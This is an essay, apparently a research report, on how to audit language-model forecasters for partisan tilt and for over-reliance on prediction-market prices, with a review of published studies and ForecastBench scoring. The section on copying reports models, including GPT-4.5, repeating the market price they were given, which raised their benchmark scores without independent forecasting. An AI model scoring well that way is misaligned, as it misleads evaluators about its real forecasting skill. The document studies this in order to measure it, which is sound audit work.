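The auditor can also ask the model to forecast the same outcome under each party, such as how likely unemployment is to exceed 5% in 2030 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, and then if a Republican does. If the model answers 30% for the Democrat and 40% for the Republican, the gap does not prove bias, and only one of the two forecasts can ever be checked against what happens.

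One check can be done before the outcome is known. Suppose the model gives an event a 30% chance if the Democrat wins and a 40% chance otherwise, and gives the Democrat a 55% chance of winning. Its overall forecast for the event should then be 0.55 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.40, or 34.5%. If its forecast is 45% when the question doesn't mention the election, at least one of its figures is wrong. For some checks of this kind, Paleka and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 between forecasters' inconsistency and their Brier scores, which are higher when forecasts are less accurate. But a consistent model can still be biased.

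Elections for governor would provide more outcomes. Before each one, the auditor could ask the forecaster for the chance of high unemployment in the state under each candidate, then score the forecast for whichever candidate won. High unemployment gets s = −1 under a Democratic governor and +1 under a Republican. A national recession would raise unemployment in both groups of states, so it would mainly affect the intercept, not the tilt. This is an advantage over comparing presidents, who govern one at a time. But states that elect Democrats may have different industries from states that elect Republicans. Any tilt may also be weaker than on questions about presidents, because governors have little control over the economy.

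### The latent-factor model

Coders give each question one of only three values, although some questions divide the parties much more than others. A latent-factor model uses the forecasts themselves to estimate each question's political charge.

The method comes from IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge 2*, a contest that the US intelligence community's research agency ran in 2019. Contestants received a continuous stream of forecasts made by individual people and competed for $250,000 in prizes by producing better ones. By the end, 304 questions had resolved. One successful approach gave more weight to people with good records and also corrected for their political biases, using the model

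error of forecaster i on question j = C_j × B_i,

where C_j is the question's political charge and B_i is the forecaster's bias. Neither is known at the start. A standard technique called matrix factorisation looks for the charges and biases whose products best reproduce the whole table of errors.

In the invented example below, each cell shows a forecast, followed in brackets by its difference from the midpoint of the two human forecasts.

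| Question | Charge | Left-leaning person | Right-leaning person | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the Democrat win the Senate race in state X? | +1 | 0.70 (+0.10) | 0.50 (−0.10) | 0.66 (+0.06) |
| Will the Republican become governor of state Y? | −1 | 0.40 (−0.10) | 0.60 (+0.10) | 0.44 (−0.06) |
| Will unemployment fall under a Democratic president? | +0.5 | 0.45 (+0.05) | 0.35 (−0.05) | 0.43 (+0.03) |
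| Will it rain in Paris tomorrow? | 0 | 0.70 (0) | 0.70 (0) | 0.70 (0) |

Each figure in brackets is the question's charge multiplied by the forecaster's bias, which is +0.10 for the left-leaning person, −0.10 for the right-leaning person and +0.06 for the model. Real forecasts would follow this formula less closely.

The example uses no outcomes, because two forecasters face the same outcome on each question and it cancels when one error is subtracted from the other. Relative bias is therefore fairly easy to measure, but it doesn't show which forecaster, if either, is unbiased. The left-leaning person might be exactly right and the right-leaning person off by 0.20.

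To find the zero point, the auditor has to measure the midpoint's errors against outcomes and regress them on the charges. If the midpoint leans Democratic by 0.02, everyone's bias rises by 0.02, and the model's goes from +0.06 to +0.08. This step needs as many questions as the ordinary tilt regression. At a spread of 0.4, an auditor using the contest's 304 questions could reliably detect only a tilt of about 0.064 or more, even if every question had been fully charged. Many were not, because they were about topics such as the price of gold and North Korean missile tests.

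X's fact-checking system uses a model of the same form to decide which notes to show beneath misleading posts. *Birdwatch* (2022), the paper that introduced it, calculates a note's predicted rating by adding four terms, each of which has an equivalent in a forecasting audit.

| Term in the fact-checking model | Equivalent in a forecasting audit |
|---|---|
| Overall tendency to rate notes helpful | Average yes bias |
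| The rater's leniency | The forecaster's own yes bias |
| The note's general helpfulness | How surprising the outcome was |
| The rater's viewpoint × the note's viewpoint | The forecaster's bias × the question's charge |

When an unlikely event happens, nearly everyone's forecast is too low. If the analysis has no term for surprise, this shared error would probably be the strongest pattern in a table of errors, rather than any political one.

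*Birdwatch* fits the model so that viewpoints explain as much of the ratings as possible before the other terms do. An audit should let the other terms explain as much as possible before partisanship does, because otherwise it could mistake a bias toward yes or a surprising outcome for partisan bias.

Measuring bias along one political dimension may not be enough. When Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the fact-checking model to 213 million ratings, they found a second kind of disagreement that was largely independent of left and right. They interpret it as trust in institutions. A language model that gave too much weight to official projections could have a similar non-partisan bias, which might be mistaken for partisan bias in a one-factor analysis.

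With two dimensions, an auditor can rotate the axes without changing any of the model's predictions, so the data alone don't determine which direction is "partisan". Andreou and Sirivianos take the direction of greatest disagreement as the main axis. An auditor could instead include people whose party is known and choose the direction that best separates Democrats from Republicans. The charges should come only from human forecasts, because if the language model's errors helped set them, chance patterns in those errors could look like bias.

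### Who chooses the questions and the outcome sources

Critics of this approach object that choosing the questions is itself political. People who care about an issue have reason to resist questions that might embarrass their side, and they may not agree on which questions are political.

This does less damage if the auditor chooses the questions before anyone knows the outcomes. An unbiased forecaster has an expected error of zero on every question, so no selection can make it look tilted on average unless the people choosing know something the forecaster doesn't. Choosing questions afterwards is riskier. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that questions written from old news reports favour events that happened, because the press seldom reports uneventful days. If an outlet mostly covered Democratic successes and Republican failures, questions based on its archive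 would make an unbiased model appear to lean Republican.

The choice of questions can still hide or exaggerate a tilt. A model might lean Democratic by 0.06 on the economy and Republican by 0.06 on crime. A test with equal numbers of questions on each subject would show no tilt, while a test on the economy alone would show a Democratic tilt of 0.06. No mix of subjects is neutral, so the auditor should report each subject separately. The auditor can also let each party nominate half of the questions, without letting either veto the other's, and compare the results from the two halves.

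Testing for tilt is harder when forecasters may distrust the source that decides the outcome. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report, so a forecast of unemployment under Trump is now partly a forecast of what the government will publish. Distrust of official figures doesn't necessarily make an unbiased forecaster look partisan. Democrats who expect inflation to rise under Trump may also expect the official figures to understate it, which narrows the gap between the parties' forecasts. That makes the question less politically charged, so the auditor needs more questions to detect a tilt.

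Actual manipulation would be worse, because a model that correctly predicted the true rate would appear to lean Democratic. Naming the source in the question helps by making clear that the forecast is for a published figure. Adding questions about private price and employment data would show whether the result depends on the government's numbers. Even independent sources involve judgment, since the Ukrainian markets relied on assessments by two groups that map the front line, not on direct observation.

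Each wrongly recorded outcome changes a question's signed error by 1. If 3% of questions wrongly resolved in the Republicans' favour, an unbiased model would appear to lean Democratic by 0.03. Mistakes that favour both parties equally would mostly add noise. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that researchers who used an AI search service to resolve questions had an error rate of 1–5%, and that Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions wrongly or controversially.

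Some political disagreements are about values. Two people can expect the same results from a policy and disagree about whether those results are good. Forecasting tests cannot measure a model's leaning on such questions.

### Tilt or bad luck

A single election can make an unbiased forecaster look heavily tilted. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of predicting before the 2024 presidential election whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments in 2025. A good forecaster estimates the chance of this if each candidate wins, then averages the two estimates, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning.

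Suppose Republicans favour 20 policies, each with an 80% chance of taking effect if the Republican wins and a 20% chance if the Democrat wins. If the election is a toss-up, the right forecast for every policy is 50%. After a Republican win, about 16 policies take effect, and a forecaster who gave the right forecast appears to lean Democratic by 0.30. After a Democratic win, about four take effect, and the same forecaster appears to lean Republican by 0.30. An overconfident forecaster who assumed a Republican win and answered 80% for every policy would look unbiased if the Republican won.

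More questions about the same election cannot solve this. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, show that a forecaster's average accuracy over N races in each of T elections has a variance of

σ² × (1 − ρ) / (N × T) + σ² × ρ / T.

The same formula applies to average tilt, and adding races shrinks only its first term. With a spread of 0.4, a correlation of 0.1 and one election, the second term alone gives a standard error of 0.126, so a measured tilt below about 0.25 would not be statistically significant however many races the auditor included. Detecting a tilt of 0.03 would take about 140 elections, even with unlimited races in each.

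Grimmer and colleagues reach similar conclusions about accuracy. A forecaster who calls 75% of presidential elections correctly would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone guessing at random. But Berry (2024) argues in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia* that several statistical methods can evaluate election forecasts in a reasonable time, and that forecasts which have survived many election cycles are probably informative. The second argument helps little with language models, because companies replace them long before they have forecast many elections. Testing a new model on old elections would bring back the leakage problem.

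An audit therefore needs questions that depend on many separate events, such as court rulings, votes in Congress, economic reports and state elections in different years. It should group questions by the event they depend on, not by subject, so that questions about tariffs and student loans belong together if both depend on who becomes president. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* also recommends several test periods with different forecast dates, so that the outcome of any one presidential election is unknown in only one of them.

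A single election is enough to compare the partisan lean of two models, because both forecast the same races. If one model gives Democrats a chance 5 percentage points higher than the other does across many races, it leans more Democratic, whatever the results. But we can't tell from one election which model is closer to the truth, because a model that routinely overestimates Democrats' chances can easily look like the better forecaster when they win more races than expected.

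## Partisan tilt found in language models so far

Nobody seems to have fully tested a language model for partisan tilt yet, which would require resolved political questions from many separate events. Researchers have instead measured the opinions models express, their estimates of what voters think, and their forecasts of single elections. Most of these results lean Democratic, but a bias toward answering yes, luck, or outdated information could explain many of them.

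### Opinions in essays and answers

People often ask chatbots to write essays, articles and song lyrics about politics. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) took 3,916 such requests from real conversations and replaced their subjects with 212 political issues, such as AI regulation. They tested eight models on a sample of 1,000 of these requests, pairing each with every issue. One of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, also rated how far each piece of writing supported or opposed the issue.

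For 20 of the issues, the models' views could be compared with those that Democratic and Republican voters had stated on the website iSideWith. On a scale from −1 (everyone opposed) to +1 (everyone in favour), the models differed from Democrats by about 0.3 on average and from Republicans by about 0.8. The models were closer to Democrats on all but three issues, and on ten issues they were more extreme than either party's voters. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly divided, at −0.04, while the models leaned against it, at about −0.5.

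A model that opposes the death penalty could still accurately forecast the number of executions next year. Röttger and colleagues removed requests to predict outcomes, such as who would win the next British election, so their results don't cover forecasts.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a Stanford study by Hall, Westwood and Grimmer. More than 10,000 Americans rated the political slant of answers that 24 models gave to 30 questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned left. Raters saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's. They saw the second strongest in models from xAI, which advertises its lack of bias.

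Hall acknowledges that a correct answer may not seem neutral. With forecasts, a reader might see a 94% chance of a Democratic House as partisan even when prediction markets give similar odds. A biased forecast could also seem neutral. Instructions to take a neutral stance made answers seem less biased, but a model could adopt balanced wording without changing its probabilities.

### Estimates of what each party's supporters think

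An election forecast depends partly on what each party's supporters believe, and researchers can check a model's estimates of those beliefs against surveys. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) gave three models the party, age, education and three other characteristics of 340 real survey respondents. The models predicted, on a five-point scale, how strongly each person agreed that vaccines are safe.

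| Model | Average error for Democrats | Average error for Republicans | Average shift across all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.67 toward "safe" |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 1.62 | 0.56 toward "not safe" |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.58 | 1.23 | Almost none |

All three models were less accurate for Republicans. The two middle columns don't show the direction of the errors, but the last column suggests that the models made different mistakes. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that every respondent would agree that vaccines are safe, so it missed all the Republicans who had doubts. A general tendency to agree with statements, like a yes bias, could produce this result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% of respondents would disagree, when only 4% did, and it probably exaggerated Republicans' doubts. Republicans' views on vaccines may also vary more, which would make them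 harder to predict from six characteristics. On a second question, about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, the differences between the parties were smaller.

Exaggeration is a more general pattern. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, asked six older models to place each party on seven-point scales for issues such as health insurance, with higher numbers for more Republican positions. They compared the answers with the positions that the parties' supporters chose for themselves. Their measure of exaggeration, γ, comes from the equation

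predicted Republican position = R + γ × (R − D),

where R and D are the average positions of actual Republicans and Democrats. If γ is 0, the prediction is accurate. The average γ was 0.44 for people and between 0.59 and 1.66 for the models, though it varied widely from issue to issue. Suppose Republicans average 4.5 on an issue and Democrats 3.5. A typical person would put Republicans at about 4.9, GPT-4 (with a γ of 0.89) would put them at 5.4, and GPT-3.5 (1.66) at 6.2. The models also placed Democrats too far to the left.

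If a model exaggerates both parties' positions equally, the two errors mostly cancel in a forecast for a closely divided electorate. But if it places Republicans 0.4 points too far right and Democrats only 0.2 points too far left, its estimate for an evenly split electorate moves 0.1 points to the right. A partisan error in a forecast can therefore come from a poor understanding of one group.

*FlockVote* (2025) describes election forecasts made by simulating voters in swing states. In simulations of Georgia in 2024, one of Alibaba's models, Qwen-Max, predicted a Democratic win even when the prompt favoured Trump, who won the state. The other models simulated the same race, so luck does not explain why Qwen-Max leaned further toward the Democrats than they did. But the models also disagreed about who would vote. Claude predicted that more than 20% of voters would stay at home or choose a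 candidate from neither major party, while Llama 3.2 predicted that none would. Errors of this kind can make a model get the winner wrong without any partisan bias.

### Daily questions during the 2024 campaign

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, questioned 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They wrote 573 questions about the election and asked each in 22 versions. The models gave more than 16 million answers (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*). All the models came out before July 2024, so they are much older and weaker than current ones.

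Some versions of each question began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am a Republican". Cen and colleagues measured the effect by using software to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculating the distance between the lists. All the models they compared responded to the user's stated identity to some degree, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro responded the most. GPT-4o was especially sensitive to party. Its answers to people who gave no identity were slightly closer to its answers to Republicans than to its answers to Democrats, which is some evidence against the idea that it treated them as Democrats.

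The differences were often in emphasis. When a self-described Democrat asked about the healthcare debate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet began with Democratic support for wider access. When a Republican asked, it began with Republican priorities such as a smaller role for government.

These distances do not measure deference in forecasts. They do not show whether answers moved left or right, and the main comparison does not seem to include election predictions. Two long answers can also score as almost identical even if one gives Harris a 45% chance and the other 55%. Some of the variation is unrelated to the user, because the models' answers also changed from day to day at a setting meant to remove randomness.

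Many of the models refused to predict the winner, so Cen and colleagues worked out implied predictions from questions about exit polls, which are surveys of people who have just voted. They asked each model how all voters would answer an exit poll question, and how each candidate's supporters would. If h is Harris's share of the vote, the answers should satisfy

all voters = h × Harris voters + (1 − h) × Trump voters.

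Suppose a model predicts that 20% of Harris voters, 60% of Trump voters and 42% of all voters will answer yes to some question. Then Harris's share of the vote, h, must be 0.45, so the model has implicitly predicted a Trump win.

GPT-4o's answers to questions about issues such as education and climate change tended to imply that Harris would win, while its answers about the candidates or how well the federal government was working tended to imply that Trump would. Sometimes no mix of the candidates' supporters could produce its figure for all voters. For example, it expected predictions of a better life for the next generation to be less common among all voters than among any candidate's supporters, which is impossible if those groups make up the electorate.

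The method also depends on accurate estimates of each group. In the invented example, if the model had overestimated the Trump voters' figure at 70%, h would have been 0.56, implying a Harris win. An auditor who used only one exit poll question could have found a lean toward either party. Together, GPT-4o's answers show inconsistency more clearly than partisan tilt.

### Harris's favourability

The most striking evidence of a Democratic lean comes from the same dataset. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata compared the models' predictions of how many voters would view each candidate favourably with five polls taken between July and October 2024. They tested nine versions of the models, some with web search.

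All nine models overpredicted Harris's favourability, by 10–40%. The median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 percentage points above the polling average, and GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo predicted well above 80%. Errors for Trump were mostly smaller and varied in direction. The models' predictions for him were 5 to 8 points below the Quinnipiac and Gallup polls but above the other three polls, exceeding ABC News/Ipsos by 10 to 15 points.

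A general tendency to answer "favourable" would raise the figures for both candidates, so it cannot explain the whole difference. If a model overestimated Harris by 12 points and was right on average about Trump, 6 points of the difference would be a lean toward the Democrat and 6 would be general positivity. Chance is not a good explanation either, since each poll questioned at least 1,000 people. But the comparison is imperfect because the models were predicting the answers of people who had voted, while three of the polls covered all adults.

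With only two candidates, we can't tell whether the models favoured Democrats or misjudged only Harris. Parikh and colleagues point out that Trump had been in the news for a decade, while Harris became a presidential candidate only shortly before the study. Models without search had learned little or nothing about her campaign. But we might expect outdated information to lower their estimates for Harris. The paper quotes an answer from 23 September in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet described a prediction of 42% as slightly better than her current polls.

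That answer also does not fit the headline result, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is one of the models that supposedly overestimated Harris. It gives her 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable, when the polls were close to an even split, so if anything it underestimates her. The answer could be an exception, although many models repeated the same figures for days.

GPT-4o's reported figure of more than 80% is also hard to reconcile with the earlier study of the same data. In that study, GPT-4o's predictions of how voters felt about Harris implied an electorate more like Trump's supporters than Harris's. An electorate that mostly viewed Harris favourably should look more like her own supporters. The software that extracted percentages from the models' written answers may have made mistakes, for instance by matching "unfavorable" when searching for "favorable". The dataset is public, but until someone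 checks it, the size of the overestimate is doubtful.

Refusals add to the uncertainty because, as Parikh and colleagues acknowledge, the models that answered may have been the more confident ones. Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro without search gave no usable figures for Harris, although Claude 3 Haiku gave them for Trump.

Web search did not consistently improve the predictions, but this was a poor test of search. Cen and colleagues limited the length of answers to save money, and many of the models with search reached the limit before answering the question. Current forecasting systems search repeatedly and have no such limit.

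### Swing states in 2024

The day before the 2024 election, Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick published a state-by-state forecast in *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*. They asked a model what percentage of the vote each candidate would win in each state, and used the probability it assigned to every whole number from 0 to 100. From these probabilities they calculated each candidate's chance of winning each state, then combined the states. In the forecast, Harris averaged 303 electoral votes to Trump's 235 and won the election in 95% of cases. Trump won the actual election by 312 to 226.

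The model generally favoured Democrats in swing states but showed no such lean in safe ones. It may still have had the same bias in both, because an error in the expected lead changes the chance of winning much more in a close race. Suppose a model adds 2 points to the Democrat's expected lead everywhere, and its uncertainty about the lead has a standard deviation of 4 points. In a tied state, the Democrat's chance rises from 50% to 69%. In a state where the Republican leads by 20 points, it stays close to zero.

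The 95% figure is also too high, because the calculation treats the states as independent. Trump won all seven swing states. The forecast is therefore little stronger as evidence of tilt than a single wrong prediction.

Out-of-date information could explain even that. The states that Biden won in 2020 were worth exactly 303 electoral votes in 2024, after the census changed the number of votes per state. The model reproduced each candidate's share of the 2020 vote to within half a percentage point on average. Its 2024 forecast may have mostly repeated the 2020 results.

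Bradshaw and colleagues also tested the model on invented contests between five Republicans and five Democrats in 2016, 2020 and 2024. The model strongly favoured the Democrats, except when Trump was the Republican candidate in 2016. It already had the information that Trump won that election. Repeating old results explains less of this tilt, because most of these contests never took place. That also means nobody can say what the right forecasts would have been.

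### A Republican error with no partisan cause

Hall, who worked on the Stanford study, found a large error in the other direction while building an automated trader for political prediction markets. *Can AI Reason About Politics?* (2026) describes how the program collected news about each question and asked Claude models to estimate the probability. The program gave Republicans a 52.9% chance of winning both the House and the Senate in 2026, when the market price was 20%.

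The program's explanation was that the elections had already taken place and the Republicans had won, but an auditor who compared its forecasts with market prices would record a 33-point error toward the Republicans. It made similar mistakes about subjects unrelated to party politics. Shortly before the start of 2026, it gave Apple's chief executive almost no chance of leaving "before 2027" because it treated 2027 as only a few days away. Stating the current date in the prompt, with a reminder to use current information, fixed most of these problems.

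The program also gave Britain's Labour party only a 4.1% chance of winning the next general election, compared with about 25% in the market. Hall suspects that the model relied too heavily on recent polls and didn't account for how Britain's voting system helps the two traditional main parties. Both mistakes went against a party of the left, but neither seems to have come from political bias.

A model that relies on old information will often favour whichever party won last time. The three clearest errors in election forecasts so far all fit this pattern.

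| Forecast | Winner of the previous election | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Bradshaw and colleagues' model, presidency in 2024 | Democrats | Toward Democrats |
| Hall's trading program, Congress in 2026 | Republicans | Toward Republicans |
| Six of Wheeler's ten chatbots without polls, Senate in 2026 | Republicans | Toward Republicans |

These cases involve different models and are too few to prove the explanation, but they suggest a way to test it. An error caused by old information should change direction when power changes hands and shrink when the model receives the date and recent news, whereas a partisan tilt should keep favouring the same party. Researchers cannot tell the two apart by testing a model only on elections that follow a Democratic victory.

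### Forecasts of the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterms were the first national US elections since language models became strong forecasters. No published study seems to have tested AI forecasts of those elections for partisan tilt.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* comes closest to measuring tilt. It compares AI-generated survey data with polling averages in 14 Senate races. On an average that gives large errors extra weight, the AI-generated data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 percentage points and the polling averages missed it by 6.4. These figures give only the size of the errors, so they do not show which party the AI-generated data favoured. Verasight also sells conventional surveys, which gives it an interest in the result. Wheeler asked each chatbot for a single answer about who would win each chamber, not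 a probability, so that test cannot measure tilt either.

Even a proper set of probabilities from 2026 would be misleading on its own, because the Democrats did so well that a tilt toward them would have looked like skill. According to Morris, Polymarket gave them a 76% chance of winning the Senate. Suppose that was the right forecast, and a model with a ten-point Democratic tilt gave them 86%. The model's Brier score would be 0.02, better than the market's 0.06. In 2024, if the presidential race was really a toss-up, a model with the same tilt would have given Harris a 60% chance and scored 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for an unbiased forecast.

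None of the studies described here asked models to forecast unemployment, inflation or growth under presidents of different parties. Surveys of people have found some of their clearest partisan gaps on these subjects, so the studies provide little evidence about the subjects where a tilt in language models might be largest.

Researchers could do some of the missing work with existing data. The dataset from the 2024 campaign includes predictions of how each state would vote, with some versions of the question asked by users who said they were Democrats or Republicans. Where the models answered, researchers could compare the forecasts each group received, which would measure deference directly without depending on who won. Podimata told Kulp that this kind of study should become routine in every US election. Repeating it would also provide forecasts from years in which different parties did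 well.

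## How much a model copies the crowd forecast it is shown

Whether a model follows a market price too closely depends partly on how accurate the price is, so an audit of copying starts by measuring the crowd's accuracy.

### How accurate crowd forecasts are

Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues studied about one million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus (*PNAS*, October 2026). Tabarrok (2026) reports in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. *The knowability of the future*, a preprint of the study, adds that calibration was already good early on, when information was scarce. But the study found that forecasts were systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas, so a price on a particular political subject may be less reliable than the overall result suggests.

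A forecast can be well calibrated without being informative, so Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, compared the markets' Brier scores with those of other forecasts. The markets consistently beat all of them except sports betting odds, which are also market prices. On geopolitics, they beat Uppsala University's statistical forecast of combat deaths.

Political markets look worse in Clinton and Huang's study of more than 2,500 of them from the last five weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), 93% of markets on the exchange PredictIt favoured the outcome that happened, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. Kalshi and especially Polymarket listed more questions about trivia, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech. After Clinton and Huang accounted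 for this, Kalshi and Polymarket were about equally accurate, but PredictIt was still more accurate than either.

These percentages are compatible with good calibration. If a perfectly calibrated market gives the favoured outcome a 67% chance on average, that outcome happens 67% of the time. Clinton and Huang's evidence on prices is more troubling, because exchanges priced the same event differently and, on 62 of the 65 days before the election, the prices of a Harris win and a Trump win did not add up to $1. Small gaps can survive because trading costs money, so the number of days doesn't show how wrong the prices were. An auditor who measures copying still has to use the price the model received, because another exchange's price may differ.

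Heavy trading is not a good reason to trust a price more. Clinton and Huang found that busier markets were no more accurate than others on similar questions. Decker found that when Polymarket traders put some of their winnings into other markets, the extra money made no difference to accuracy in the short run.

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that cheap ones paid out far less often than buyers needed to break even, while expensive ones earned a small profit. A model that copies a market price of 5% will therefore tend to overestimate the event's probability, and an auditor could mistake the market's error for a bias toward yes in the model.

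### Whether market prices favour a party

How much of a market's partisan tilt a model takes on depends on the weight, w, that it gives the market:

tilt of the final forecast = w × market's tilt + (1 − w) × model's own tilt.

If the market leans Republican by 0.04, the model on its own leans Democratic by 0.08, and w is two thirds, the two leans cancel. The model would still lean Democratic on any question without a market.

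*Bellwether Political Prediction Markets Dataset* (Hall and Paschal, 2026) provides data for measuring how much the market contributes. Their Stanford project, Bellwether, tracks more than 23,000 political markets on Polymarket and Kalshi. Its *Live analysis of prediction market accuracy* reports a combined Brier score of 0.08 for the two exchanges one day before an election, when much of the uncertainty has gone.

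Bellwether tests market prices for party bias in two ways. The first test groups races by the market's probability of a Republican win and charts that probability against the share of races Republicans won in each group. If Republicans win more often than the prices imply, the market underestimates them. The second test regresses the market's error on the candidate's party and the exchange. Bellwether presents the results as charts that update with new elections and draws no written conclusion about whether prices favour a party.

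The calibration chart is the safer of the two tests. The regression seems to measure how far the market's price for the winner fell below 100%, which can differ between parties even when the market is unbiased. Suppose a market gives Republicans a 60% chance in each of 100 races and they win 60 of them. The market is perfectly calibrated, but its price was 40 points below 100% for each Republican winner and 60 points below for each Democratic winner. The regression would make the market appear to underestimate Democrats. Both tests also need many separate elections, for the same reason that tests of language models do.

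### Four measures of copying

The simplest measure of copying is the correlation between a model's forecasts and the prices it received. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.994 for GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench. The model repeated the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the price. Copying the price made GPT-4.5 the highest-scoring language model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and is now long out of date, so these results don't describe current models.

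A high correlation doesn't require exact copying. If a model turned every price c into 0.1 + 0.8c, its forecasts would have a correlation of 1 with the prices, yet it would raise a price of 5% to 14%. A forecaster that never saw the price can also end up close to it by finding the same news. Alur and colleagues ran their system on open markets in August 2025 with prediction market sites blocked, so it could not see the prices. The mean squared gap between its forecasts and the market prices fell from 0.091 without search to 0.052 with it.

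Another measure is the share of forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports shares of up to 67% for leading ForecastBench entries. Dominus is a pseudonym, and the entry with the highest share is anonymous. This measure can overstate copying because about half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%. If the price is 1%, a competent forecaster may land within half a point of it without copying. Counting only questions with prices between, say, 20% and 80% would give a clearer result.

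Neither measure can show where a forecast came from. Dominus describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system did as well as the market at forecasting Federal Reserve interest rate decisions. A system that copied the market would do equally well, and this one apparently relied on services that track market prices.

Paired runs give direct evidence of the price's influence. The auditor asks the same question in separate conversations, once with the price and once without it. If the model's forecast is m without the price, c is the price, and f is the forecast with it, then the weight on the price is

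w = (f − m) / (c − m).

A model that moves from 40% to 64% after seeing a crowd price of 70% has given the price a weight of 0.24/0.30, or 0.8. The formula is unstable when m and c are close, so the auditor should estimate w from many questions by fitting a line to f − m against c − m.

Random variation between conversations makes this estimate too high if w is below 1, because a random error in m shifts both sides of the comparison in the same direction. Suppose the model's usual forecast differs from the price with a standard deviation of 0.2, and its answers vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimate would then be 0.6 when the true weight is 0.5. Averaging several answers for m reduces the overestimate.

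An auditor needs outcomes to judge how closely a model should follow the crowd. Alur and colleagues looked for the mix of their system's forecast and the market price that best matched the outcomes, with the two weights adding up to 1. The price's weight in that mix is w*, defined earlier, and a model has consensus bias if it gives the price more weight than that.

| Questions | System's Brier score | Market's Brier score | Best weight on the system | Best weight on the market |
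|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily traded markets (1,610 questions) | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| ForecastBench markets (76 questions) | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 | 0.14 |

On heavily traded markets, the system was less accurate than the price but still received a third of the weight in a combination of the two, which scored 0.106, better than either alone. The 95% confidence interval for the system's weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47. This interval may be too narrow, because the 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, each used at five different dates.

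The ForecastBench result is harder to interpret. The interval for the system's weight runs from 0.42 to 1.00, and the mix scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system's 0.075 alone. That 0.075 also matches the system's score in the run where it received the market price. If those forecasts already included the price, the market's low weight means only that the system used the price well.

### The score for submitting the price unchanged

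The reanalysis by Dominus asks what an entrant would score on ForecastBench's market questions by submitting the price it received. The benchmark gives entrants a price from about ten days before forecasts are due. On 11 August 2026, the answer was 70.93 on the Brier Index, a scale from 0 to 100 on which higher is better. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the index as

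(1 − √Brier score) × 100.

To compare entrants who answered different questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from the entrant's on the same questions, using the market price on the day forecasts are due. An entrant who submitted that day's price would therefore have an adjusted score of 0.

ForecastBench then adds the market's average Brier score across all resolved market questions, which was 0.076935, and converts the total to the index. For a copier of the due-date price, this gives

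(1 − √0.076935) × 100 = 72.26.

The price that entrants receive is older and less accurate. On the 3,175 questions for which Dominus had both prices, the older one scored 0.084268 and the newer one 0.076674, a difference of 0.007594. Adding this penalty gives the score for submitting the older price unchanged:

(1 − √(0.076935 + 0.007594)) × 100 = 70.93.

The Forecasting Research Institute's documents support the method. Kučinskas and colleagues give the same formula for the index, and Bastani and colleagues confirm that the market's Brier score sets the difficulty of market questions and that the price in the prompt is typically ten days old. Neither document gives the two numerical inputs, which Dominus calculated from the institute's published data. The method also reproduces the superforecasters' leaderboard score of 75.6. They scored 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions and the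 market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Adding 0.076935 and converting to the index gives 75.58.

Kučinskas and colleagues mistakenly wrote that the index, like the Brier score, always rewards honest forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute has since corrected this and says that rankings are unaffected. The derivation is also unaffected, because each value of the index still corresponds to a single Brier score.

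The reference score changes as more questions resolve. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts, made in 2024, had not changed. The figures below should therefore be compared only with others from about the same date.

| Forecasts on market questions | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 50 | 0.250 |
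| ForecastBench's baseline models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The price entrants receive, unchanged | 70.93 | 0.085 |
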